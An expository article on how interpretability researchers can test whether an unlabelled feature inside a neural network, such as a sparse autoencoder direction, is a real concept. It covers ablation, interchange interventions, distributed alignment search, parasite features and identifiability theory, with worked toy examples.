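# How to confirm a concept found inside a neural network when people have no name for it

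## What it means to find a concept that has no name

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most of its findings show that some part of the network's internal activity rises and falls with something people already have a word for, such as the grammatical number of a noun. Other methods search this activity without starting from a list of known concepts. One such search returns thousands of internal variables, and nobody can say what many of them stand for. Some of these unexplained variables are probably by-products of the search. Others correspond to things that specialists have a name for, but nobody has checked that name against the variable yet. A few might be concepts that the network has formed but people haven't. These are the hardest to confirm, because the field's strictest tests compare the network with a variable that the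 researcher has already defined.

### Reading a feature and removing it

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, call a single entry in that list a neuron. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, such as 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

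A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that takes a value on every input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, distinguishes the feature vector (the direction itself) from the feature activation (a number for how strongly the feature is present in a given input). A feature has both even if people have no word for it.

The usual way to find features without labels is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on activations recorded from the first. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write as

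$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is its value on this input, $b$ is a constant offset and $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the sum fails to capture. An encoder computes the values and a decoder stores the directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the encoder as $\sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ keeps the values non-negative and mostly zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, usually plus a penalty for using many features at once. Some versions instead keep only the $k$ largest values. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used 16,384 features and $k = 64$.

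This objective is attractive because none of its terms refers to anything a person would recognise. Marks and colleagues point out that supervised methods for finding directions need a hypothesis beforehand, and that models often do things in ways nobody had hypothesised.

In a toy example with two neurons and three features, feature A has the direction (0.6, 0.8), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 1). On some input the two neurons have values 5 and 4. Suppose the encoder computes A's value as 1.25 times the second neuron, which gives 5, and B's value as the first neuron minus 0.75 times the second, which gives 2, while C gets zero. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4), which matches the original values exactly. Suppose also that the next layer scores "are" against "is" by adding the first neuron to half the second, which gives 5 + 2 = 7.

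Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves activations of (2, 0) and a score of 2. The score drops by 5, which is the feature's indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues define this effect as the difference in some output measure between a normal run and a run in which the experimenter has set one internal quantity to another value. That value can be zero or, for example, an average over many inputs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead. Adding 5 more units of A to the original activations would change them to (8, 8) and raise the score to 12. A stricter related method, the interchange intervention, copies in activity from a second input and compares the output with a prediction. Ablation and steering work on unnamed features because the experimenter doesn't need to know what A responds to, but for the same reason they leave much about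 the feature unknown.

In the toy case, the point (5, 4) is also exactly 5 of B plus 4 of C. A penalty on the sum of the values favours the first reading, whose sum is 7 rather than 9, but a hard limit of two active features allows both. The same ambiguity arises in real dictionaries, in far more dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity and are underdetermined as mechanisms.

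### Three ways for a label to be missing

Interpretability papers use "feature" for several kinds of object; *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic confusion, in which the word sometimes means an internal component of the model and sometimes the property of the input that the component responds to, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The features an autoencoder finds are vehicles. An unlabelled concept is the content of such a vehicle, meaning what the feature responds to or does, when no existing human term predicts the feature's values well.

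Some current definitions of a feature do not cover concepts that have no name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature relative to a concept *c*, and requires the feature's activation to predict the presence of *c* and be causally relevant to it. A definition by Freiesleben, quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), also starts from a human concept. Nobody can check whether a feature meets either definition without first specifying the concept.

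A feature can lack a label because nobody has matched it to an existing name. *InterPLM* (2024) describes autoencoder features from a protein language model, a network that learns from amino-acid sequences. One cluster of features matched no annotation in Swiss-Prot, a standard protein database, yet the researchers identified it as a detector of glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that biologists know well. Cases like this make raw counts of unlabelled features nearly useless as counts of new concepts. *RumiFold* (2026), which studies a language model for protein folding and function, reports that 13.7% of one model's features received a label from a list of more than 9,000 annotations, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The remaining 86.3% may include features for known concepts, because the labelling rule counts a missing annotation as a negative and so lowers a feature's score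 when it fires correctly on a protein nobody has annotated.

Whether a concept has a name also depends on whose vocabulary is used. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, observe that "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor's explanation but meaningless to the patient. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher may have no name for a feature that a colleague in another field would recognize as familiar.

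In a different case, the quantity is familiar and only its relevance is new. For example, a network that predicts loan defaults might rely on the weekday the applicant applied. The discovery that the weekday predicts defaults may be startling, but people already have the concept of a weekday. A researcher can therefore compute it for every input and run any label-based test, without needing a substitute for labels.

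The remaining case is a concept that people do not hold. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets and focus on the machine concepts that humans lack. Their example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest it may have come from a general pattern that humans had not thought of. One move is weak evidence of such a pattern, since AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before it played. AlphaZero, a later program, is a better example, because four top grandmasters learned chess concepts that researchers had extracted from it.

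One objection is that somebody could describe any such concept in existing language, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues concede this may be true, but reply that a long, cumbersome description can't replace a word. For testing, the objection matters more than the reply, because a paragraph of ordinary English that predicts a feature's values well gives the researcher what a label would have provided. A concept therefore needs more than the lack of a word to count as the third case.

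The opposite mistake is to label a feature too soon, because a familiar label can hide an unfamiliar concept. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that correlated reasonably well with sentiment in movie reviews and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather label it a machine concept that overlaps with sentiment, since knowing that the two overlap doesn't explain how they differ.

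All of these cases look alike at first. Researchers have a direction and inputs that activate it, but no term that fits. A failed search for a name supports the third case only as far as the search was thorough, and it does nothing to rule out a fourth possibility, that there is no concept there at all.

### What "this concept is real" can mean

Somebody who says that an unnamed concept is real may be asserting any of four things.

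| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The feature reappears when someone repeats the search | New runs contain nothing close to it |
| Use | The model's output depends on the feature | Ablating it does no more than ablating a random feature of similar size and frequency |
| Content | The feature responds to something definite that a person or another model can state or learn | Neither descriptions nor examples help anyone predict its values on new inputs |
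| Reference to the world | Its values track something outside the model | They track only the model's own processing, or an accident of one dataset |

Researchers in other fields make related distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes internal states that carry information, states whose information is useful, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) formalises four relations between stimulus features, neural responses and their downstream effects, and finds that few studies provide evidence for all four. Stability is more of a worry for autoencoder features than for brain cells, because a brain cell exists whether or not an algorithm picks it out, while an autoencoder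 feature initially exists as the output of one training run.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up features from different runs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular) in both the encoder and the decoder. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. This figure depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features are stable when up to 64 can be active at once, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256.

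Failing to reappear in a new training run isn't enough reason to dismiss a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and estimated the probability that a new run would contain a close match for each feature. Most features almost always reappeared, but a smaller group rarely did. Yet in every run, the features in this smaller group spanned much the same region of activation space. The runs had apparently divided that region into different directions, as is possible with the toy point (5, 4). Williams and colleagues doubt on philosophical grounds that a network must have one true decomposition. If an unnamed candidate is unstable, that is evidence against the individual direction, but the region around it may still hold something real.

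A model is somewhat more likely to use stable features than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable features worsened the model's predictions far more than masking four times as many unstable ones. But this is a pattern across thousands of features, so stability gives any one candidate decent odds of being used at best. A feature can recur in every run because the information is present in the activations, even if no later layer uses it. Baker and colleagues make the more general point that a state can hold goal-relevant information in an easily decodable format and still play no part in behaviour.

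Good performance by a whole dictionary also doesn't confirm its individual features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (word fragments). On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, one version trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference but shared only 2.2% of its features. At 50 million tokens, the share was still only 28.9%.

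A feature can have an accurate description even if it doesn't reappear in a second run or the network doesn't use it. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for definite articles and similar words in legal language whose written description scored 0.91 out of 1 at picking out the texts that activate it. Its nearest counterpart in a second run was a feature for punctuation and short connecting words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and in many settings these scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models. The random networks had learned nothing, so their features could not reflect any learned computation. These features mostly picked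 out one or a few particular tokens, a regularity already present in the text.

Conversely, a large effect on the output does not show what a feature represents. The toy feature A moved the score by 5, but it could have stood for plural subjects, words ending in "s" or something without a name. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's response correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture, so correlation alone does not show which of these the cell represents.

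The easiest claim to assume by accident is that a feature refers to something in the world. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that were suspected of being training artefacts because they are active on a large share of inputs. They found that many of these features have functions that can be named. One class regulates entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Such a feature can be stable, in use and easy to describe, yet concern only the model's own output.

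Many philosophers want more than correlation with some outside quantity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) attributes such criteria to Harding (2023) and disputes the last one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. The possibility of error creates a practical difficulty whichever definition is right, because calling an activation mistaken requires an independent way to tell whether the property was present. For a car detector, someone can check the photograph. For an unnamed feature, the only record of when the concept is present is the feature itself, so by that record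 it can never be wrong. The claim that it tracks something in the world stays untestable until there is a second way to detect that thing, such as a measurement or an outcome that the model never saw.

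## Theory: why swapping activations tests only a variable specified in advance

The field's strictest causal tests rest on a framework called causal abstraction. Before testing the network, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain it. The network counts as running that algorithm if changing a quantity inside the network affects the output in the same way as changing the matching quantity in the algorithm. The algorithm provides an independent check, which an unnamed feature lacks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formal theory and uses it to describe many other techniques, including ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders.

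### A swap with a predicted answer

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab explain the test with a small network that adds three numbers. If the network always gets the total right, it might add the first two numbers and then the third, or it might combine all three in one step. Its answers would be the same either way.

The researcher first writes a high-level causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. In the example, S is the sum of the first two inputs, w is a copy of the third, and the output is S + w. The researcher then proposes an alignment, which pairs each variable with a part of the network. Here, one hidden unit is the candidate site for S. The alignment is a separate claim from the causal model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions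 does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignments may also exist between the same two models.

To get a prediction, the researcher runs the algorithm on a base input, [1, 3, 5], where S is 4 and the output is 9. On a source input, [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the output is 15. Putting the source's S into the base calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then performs the interchange intervention by running the network on both inputs, copying the candidate site's activity from the source run into the base run, and letting the rest of the computation finish. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. The prediction is demanding because 14 is not the correct total for either input, so the network wouldn't produce it just by adding correctly.

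Rival hypotheses predict different outputs. The swap would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 if the site held only the first number, or 15 if it held the whole total. Some pairs are informative because the hypothesis predicts no change in the output. With [2, 2, 6] as the source, S is again 4, so the output should stay at 9, but it would rise to 10 if the site held only the first number.

A collection of such pairs, each with the output expected after the swap, is a counterfactual dataset. The score over the whole dataset is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

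$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)=H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset, and each $(b,s)$ is a pair of base and source inputs. Inside the bracket, the left side is the output of the network $N$ on $b$ when the activity at site $Z$ is replaced with its activity on $s$. The right side is the output of the high-level model $H$ on $b$ when the value of the variable $V$ is replaced with its value on $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so 90 agreements in 100 swaps give an IIA of 0.9. If the task has two equally common answers, guessing alone gives an IIA of about 0.5.

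The meaning of the site's activity also comes from the high-level model rather than from the activations themselves. In *Causal Abstraction*, the site's state on [4, 5, 6] stands for 9 because the algorithm computes 9 on that input. If two inputs leave the site in the same state but the algorithm assigns them different values, the alignment fails. The swaps then test whether the network's behavior matches the algorithm's.

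### Learning which direction to swap

A variable can be spread across several neurons. Suppose the addition network mixes S and w across two neurons, whose values are 0.6S − 0.8w and 0.8S + 0.6w. The base input then gives (−1.6, 6.2) and the source gives (0.6, 10.8). The next layer recovers the total by taking 1.4 times the second neuron and subtracting 0.2 times the first. If the hypothesis is right, swapping S should give a total of 14. Swapping only the first neuron gives 8.56 and swapping only the second gives 15.44, so a neuron-by-neuron test would wrongly reject the hypothesis. But S lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where the base has the value 4 and the source 9. Swapping that value adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base activations, giving (1.4, 10.2), from which the next layer computes 14.

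In a trained network, nobody knows the direction beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation of a layer's activations, which expresses them in new coordinates without losing information. For each pair in the counterfactual dataset, it replaces a chosen number of these coordinates with those from the source input, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. A loss function measures how far the output is from the high-level model's prediction. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, then adjusts the rotation to reduce this loss, while the network and the high-level model stay fixed.

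The predicted output is therefore used to train the rotation as well as to evaluate it. Geiger and colleagues call this output a "counterfactual gold label" and compute it from the high-level model. Without it, the search would have no basis for choosing one rotation over another. A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap, but the researcher still has to supply the causal model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes such methods as "what-then-where" because the researcher chooses an algorithm and then looks for its place in the network.

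Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true, because both pairs match in the first and neither does in the second. Their hypothesis had a variable for each pair, recording whether its objects match. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. A rival hypothesis, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, scored near 0.5. The DAS scores are for the data used to train the rotation. So DAS can reject a hypothesis even if its algorithm solves the task perfectly.

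A variable can score perfectly on the swap test and still misdescribe what the network stores, as Geiger and colleagues found in their second experiment. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. A variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", scored 1.00. But a second rotation split the same region into parts for the identities of the two words, and these scored up to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the region stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

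### The same swap with an anonymous feature

Now suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on the addition network yields a feature that nobody can describe. Its value is 0.5 on [1, 3, 5] and 2 on [4, 5, 6]. The researcher can swap it as before, by adding 1.5 units of its direction to the base activations. The network then outputs 12.

| Step | Site for the sum of the first two numbers | Anonymous feature |
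|---|---|---|
| Variable's value on [4, 5, 6] under the hypothesis | 9 | None |
| Predicted output after the swap | 14 | None |
| Network's output after the swap | 14 | 12 |
| Contribution to the IIA | 1 | Undefined |

The output changed from 9 to 12, so the researcher has learned that the feature affects it. But the right side of the formula is still blank, because nobody has stated what value the variable takes on [4, 5, 6] or what the output should be once the base run receives that value. So an output of 12 is neither a success nor a failure, and the same would be true of 11 or 40.

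DAS doesn't help with an unnamed feature, because its loss has no target. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a test of the hypothesis that a layer's activity consists of separate parts encoding particular variables, and for an unnamed feature there is no such hypothesis yet. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat finding features without supervision and aligning features with high-level variables as separate topics.

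The researcher can try to work backwards from the 12. The feature might carry the first number, since 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, or the sum of the second and third, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. This one swap is consistent with both guesses, but each guess predicts the output for other pairs, so the researcher can test them without having a name for the feature. With [2, 9, 9] as the source, the first guess predicts 10 and the second predicts 19.

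### The test needs a rule, and the rule needs no name

The formula for IIA doesn't depend on what the variable is called, so renaming S "blick" would leave every prediction the same. Nor does the variable need an existing name. English has no word for "the larger of the first two numbers minus the third, or zero if that is negative", but anybody can compute it for any input. Its value and a rule for how the output depends on it are enough to predict the result of every swap.

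The test needs a specification, a rule fixed in advance that gives the variable's value on every input and the output expected after a swap. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature with the same division, into an input side that determines its values and an output side that determines their effects.

To test a variable, researchers need a rule for assigning it a value on each input, and a name alone doesn't provide one. The word "sentiment", for example, doesn't settle what value to give a review that calls a film "not bad for a sequel". Researchers usually get sentiment values from people who have read the reviews. Familiar words are useful because anyone who understands them can easily supply values for new inputs. For a concept that people don't hold, the values would have to come from another source, such as a program, a laboratory measurement or a separate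 classifier with no access to the network's activations. Whether an algorithm could instead learn the high-level variables from data is a separate theoretical question.

A researcher could define the variable's value as the feature's own activation, and the expected output as whatever the network produces with that activation in place, but the test would then be circular. For the pair above, the prediction would be 12, the network would output 12, and the IIA would be 1. The IIA would also be 1 for a random direction, so the score is uninformative.

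A partial version of this shortcut is testable. The researcher takes the activation as the variable's value but specifies its effect on the output independently, for example "the total rises by twice the rise in activation". This rule predicts 9 + 2 × 1.5 = 12 for the first pair and could fail on others, at least in a network that isn't linear. If its predictions kept succeeding, they would support a claim about what the feature does to the output. They would not show which inputs the feature responds to, which is probably most of what people want to know about a concept.

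A rule can be independent of a feature's activation even if the researcher used the activation to come up with it. For example, they might study the hundred inputs that activate the feature most strongly, guess a pattern and write it down. The rule is independent if they can work out its values for new inputs without looking at the activation, because those values can turn out to be wrong. The researcher also has to fix the rule before seeing the results of the swaps that will test it. Otherwise they could revise it after every failure until it was just a list of the feature's own values.

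Whether a feature counts as mistaken depends on which algorithm the researcher compares the network with. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm for judging whether two objects are the same, but treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network better, but under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. The network misrepresents the pair only relative to the simpler algorithm. To call a feature wrong, a researcher therefore needs a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be better at predicting new behaviour.

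So swap tests don't necessarily require a label. But a researcher who can't describe when a feature is active usually can't write a rule for it either, and the strictest test can't begin until a rule comes from another source.

### How much freedom the search can have

Even with a good rule, the score depends on how freely the researcher searches for the matching part of the network. Restricting DAS to rotations assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. Growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways is a reason to allow more flexible maps between activations and variables. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test becomes trivial if any invertible map is allowed. For any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets certain assumptions, some invertible map makes every swap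 produce the predicted output.

The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Every possible output must be reachable from each layer. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task. Roughly, the proof works because each input produces unique activations, so an arbitrary map can identify which inputs went into a swap. Since every output is reachable, the map can then send the mixed activations to ones that produce the output the algorithm would give, in effect carrying out the algorithm for the network.

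Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice by training an invertible neural network. In their language task, a sentence names two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The map reached an IIA of 100% even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that can do the task. When the map was limited to rotations, the IIA and the model's accuracy rose roughly together as the model trained. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally.

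The original DAS paper contained a hint of the problem. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks that performed at chance. IIA did not rise when the hidden layer was small, but it did once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They took the result as reassurance that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result also shows that a large enough search space can produce some agreement by itself.

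The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. But in their other tests the maps did generalise to unseen data, so testing on held-out examples that closely resemble the training data is weak protection.

In their reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle against loose definitions of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. They keep their own definition, arguing that even a contrived map gives a researcher real control over the network and so still counts as implementation in a minimal sense. But they say such a map may lack explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what the network does in situations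 outside the original test. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

The failure on new names supports this reply, but another part of the reply is less convincing. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps strikingly difficult to learn. This is true of the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, for which even a flexible map stayed near 50%. For the other algorithms in the same task, the learned maps scored close to 100%.

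Allowing only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes a thought experiment that is easiest to follow with numbers. In a hypothetical language model, one neuron is −2 for masculine subjects and +2 for feminine ones, and no later layer reads it. Another neuron is −1 for singular subjects, and a positive value would lead to a plural verb. Swapping the gender neuron's value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes nothing. But copying the value along a direction at 45° to both neurons from the feminine sentence into the masculine one adds half the gender difference of 4 to each neuron. The number neuron therefore moves from −1 to +1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap seems to confirm an absurd algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs.

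Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. They proved that invertible linear maps can produce such features under fairly mild conditions, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions. They also found the gender-to-number case in Pythia-1b, a small open language model, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates.

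Their other main example is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one. If the model has a variable for the carry, copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using the same kind of linear map, Sutter and colleagues found a direction in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that passed these swap tests much better than directions found with rotations. Yet when they removed the two dimensions that were supposed to represent the carry, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently has little need for the dimensions identified by the swap tests. They caution that networks can compensate for removed parts, so the small drop is strong evidence rather than proof. They conclude that a feature must pass swap tests to be faithful to the network's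 computation, but that passing them isn't enough.

An autoencoder feature has one advantage over a DAS direction, which is that its direction is fixed before anyone writes a rule for it. Both of Sutter and colleagues' results depend on finding a suitable map, and here the researcher has no map to adjust until the outputs match. The autoencoder could still have merged two unrelated directions into one feature, which Sutter and colleagues mention but don't test. With an unnamed feature, the researcher's freedom is mostly in choosing the rule. A long enough rule can match any finite set of swaps, just as a flexible enough map can, so a match is stronger evidence when the rule is short and the test inputs differ in kind from those the researcher used to come up with it.

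## Theory: what can be learned when no variable is specified

When nobody can write a rule for a variable, an algorithm might still learn the variable from recordings of the network. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a variable that underlies the data but doesn't appear in it. Without further assumptions, many different sets of latent variables fit the data equally well, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring the right set.

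### Many answers fit the same data

Suppose an autoencoder encodes each moment of an audio recording as two numbers. One version stores the loudness of the speech, 3, and the loudness of the music, 1. Another stores their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. The second version's decoder can recover the speech as (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and the music as (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, so both versions reconstruct the recording equally well, and nothing in the recording favours one pair of variables over the other.

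Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the general form of this argument. For an encoder $r$, a decoder $q$ and any invertible transformation $a$,

$$\lVert x-q(r(x))\rVert^2=\lVert x-(q\circ a)(a^{-1}\circ r(x))\rVert^2$$

On the right, $a^{-1}$ remixes the encoder's numbers and $a$ undoes the remixing before the decoder uses them, so the reconstruction error does not change for any input. This argument requires an encoder and decoder flexible enough to include these extra steps. Sparsity rules out most remixes because they would activate many features at once, but it can still leave more than one solution, as with the toy point (5, 4).

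Knowing that the latent variables are statistically independent is not enough to identify them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that a nonlinear mixture of independent variables can be separated into independent variables in infinitely many ways.

A latent variable is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together leave only one answer. Theorists usually settle for a weaker guarantee, which Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, write as

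$$P_\theta(X)=P_{\theta'}(X)\;\Rightarrow\;\theta\sim\theta'$$

If two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ produce the same distribution of data, they must be equivalent in some stated sense. A common choice is to treat models as equivalent if they differ only in the order of their variables and the scale of each one. Speech can then be the first or second variable, in any units, but the guarantee rules out a model whose variables are the sum and difference of the original two.

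Fokkema and colleagues need labels only after this step, to match each recovered variable to a human concept. A concept without a name could not be matched, but the guarantee from the earlier step would still cover it. In principle, then, assumptions can partly replace labels.

Joshi and colleagues list three sources of such assumptions: interventions, which can provide, for example, pairs of recordings from before and after a change; natural variation across times or contexts; and restrictions on the solution, such as requiring sparsity or limiting how latent variables combine to produce the data. In practice, the data must also contain the right contrasts. If every change of sentiment in a collection of texts comes with a change of topic, an algorithm may recover a mixture of the two but can't separate them.

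Another possible restriction is to assume that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, as Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) do in *Beyond the Black Box*. By simplest, they mean having few links between concepts. They apply this to image generators, where a high-level concept such as "bicycle" depends on a particular arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars. Under this assumption and others, such as that the image contains enough information to recover every concept, they prove that each concept is unique up to order and an invertible change of scale. The guarantee depends on there being few links, and the concepts in a real generator may have many.

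### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning, which Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed in the mid-2010s, defines a variable by what it causes. The method starts from a large set of detailed states, such as all the activity patterns that a layer can have. Two states belong to the same group if setting the system to either one gives the same distribution of effects:

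$$s\sim s'\iff P(\text{effect}\mid do(s))=P(\text{effect}\mid do(s'))$$

Here $do(s)$ means that an experimenter puts the system into state $s$ rather than waiting for that state to occur. Each group then becomes one value of a new variable, which is defined before anyone names it.

Suppose a network's hidden state is a pair of whole numbers $(p, q)$, each from 0 to 3, and its output is $p + q$. An experimenter who tries all 16 states will see only seven different outputs.

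| Group | Hidden states | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0) | 0 |
| B | (0,1), (1,0) | 1 |
| C | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | 2 |
| D | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) | 3 |
| E | (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | 4 |
| F | (2,3), (3,2) | 5 |
| G | (3,3) | 6 |

The groups are an unnamed variable with seven values. The experimenter can use them to predict the result of every swap. For example, if one input puts the network in state (1,3) and another puts it in (3,1), copying the second state into the first run should leave the output at 4.

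In this network the prediction is trivial, because the groups only restate the outputs. It becomes a real test if the next layer also receives another number, $r$. Suppose the experimenter formed the groups with $r = 1$. If the output is $(p + q) \times r$, the same groups hold at $r = 2$, where (1,3) and (3,1) both give 8. But if the output is $p + q \times r$, those two states give 7 and 5. No two states have the same effects at both values of $r$, so each of the 16 states needs its own group again, and the seven-valued variable appeared only because the first test fixed $r$ at 1.

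The grouping is unique once the researcher has chosen the states, interventions and effects to consider. It doesn't determine whether the network "really" stores $p$ and $q$ or some other pair of numbers. To find out which inputs lead to group E, the researcher still has to run the network and read its hidden state. Real activations are continuous, so two states almost never have exactly the same effects, and the researcher has to decide how much difference to ignore.

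Groups based only on observations can reflect correlation rather than causation. For example, a barometer reading predicts rain, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, apart from rare coincidences, identifying the causal groups only requires merging observational ones. Researchers can therefore use observations to find candidate groups, then run experiments to determine which to combine.

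The method has rediscovered at least one known concept. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (2016), Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues applied it to wind and sea-surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific. They gave the algorithm no record of past El Niño events, the irregular periods of unusual warmth in that part of the ocean, but its groups still included El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. Clustering the temperature maps alone did not find El Niño, so the relation between wind and temperature mattered. These groups came from observation, because nobody can set the winds over the Pacific. The researchers could recognise the result only because climate scientists already had the concept.

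### Finding factors in the wiring

Grouping whole states becomes impractical when a layer has many neurons. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, instead look at which neurons influence which others. They assume that every influence passes from a neuron to one of a small number of hidden factors, and from that factor to a later neuron. A diagram of these links is a factor graph, and each factor is a candidate for an unnamed variable.

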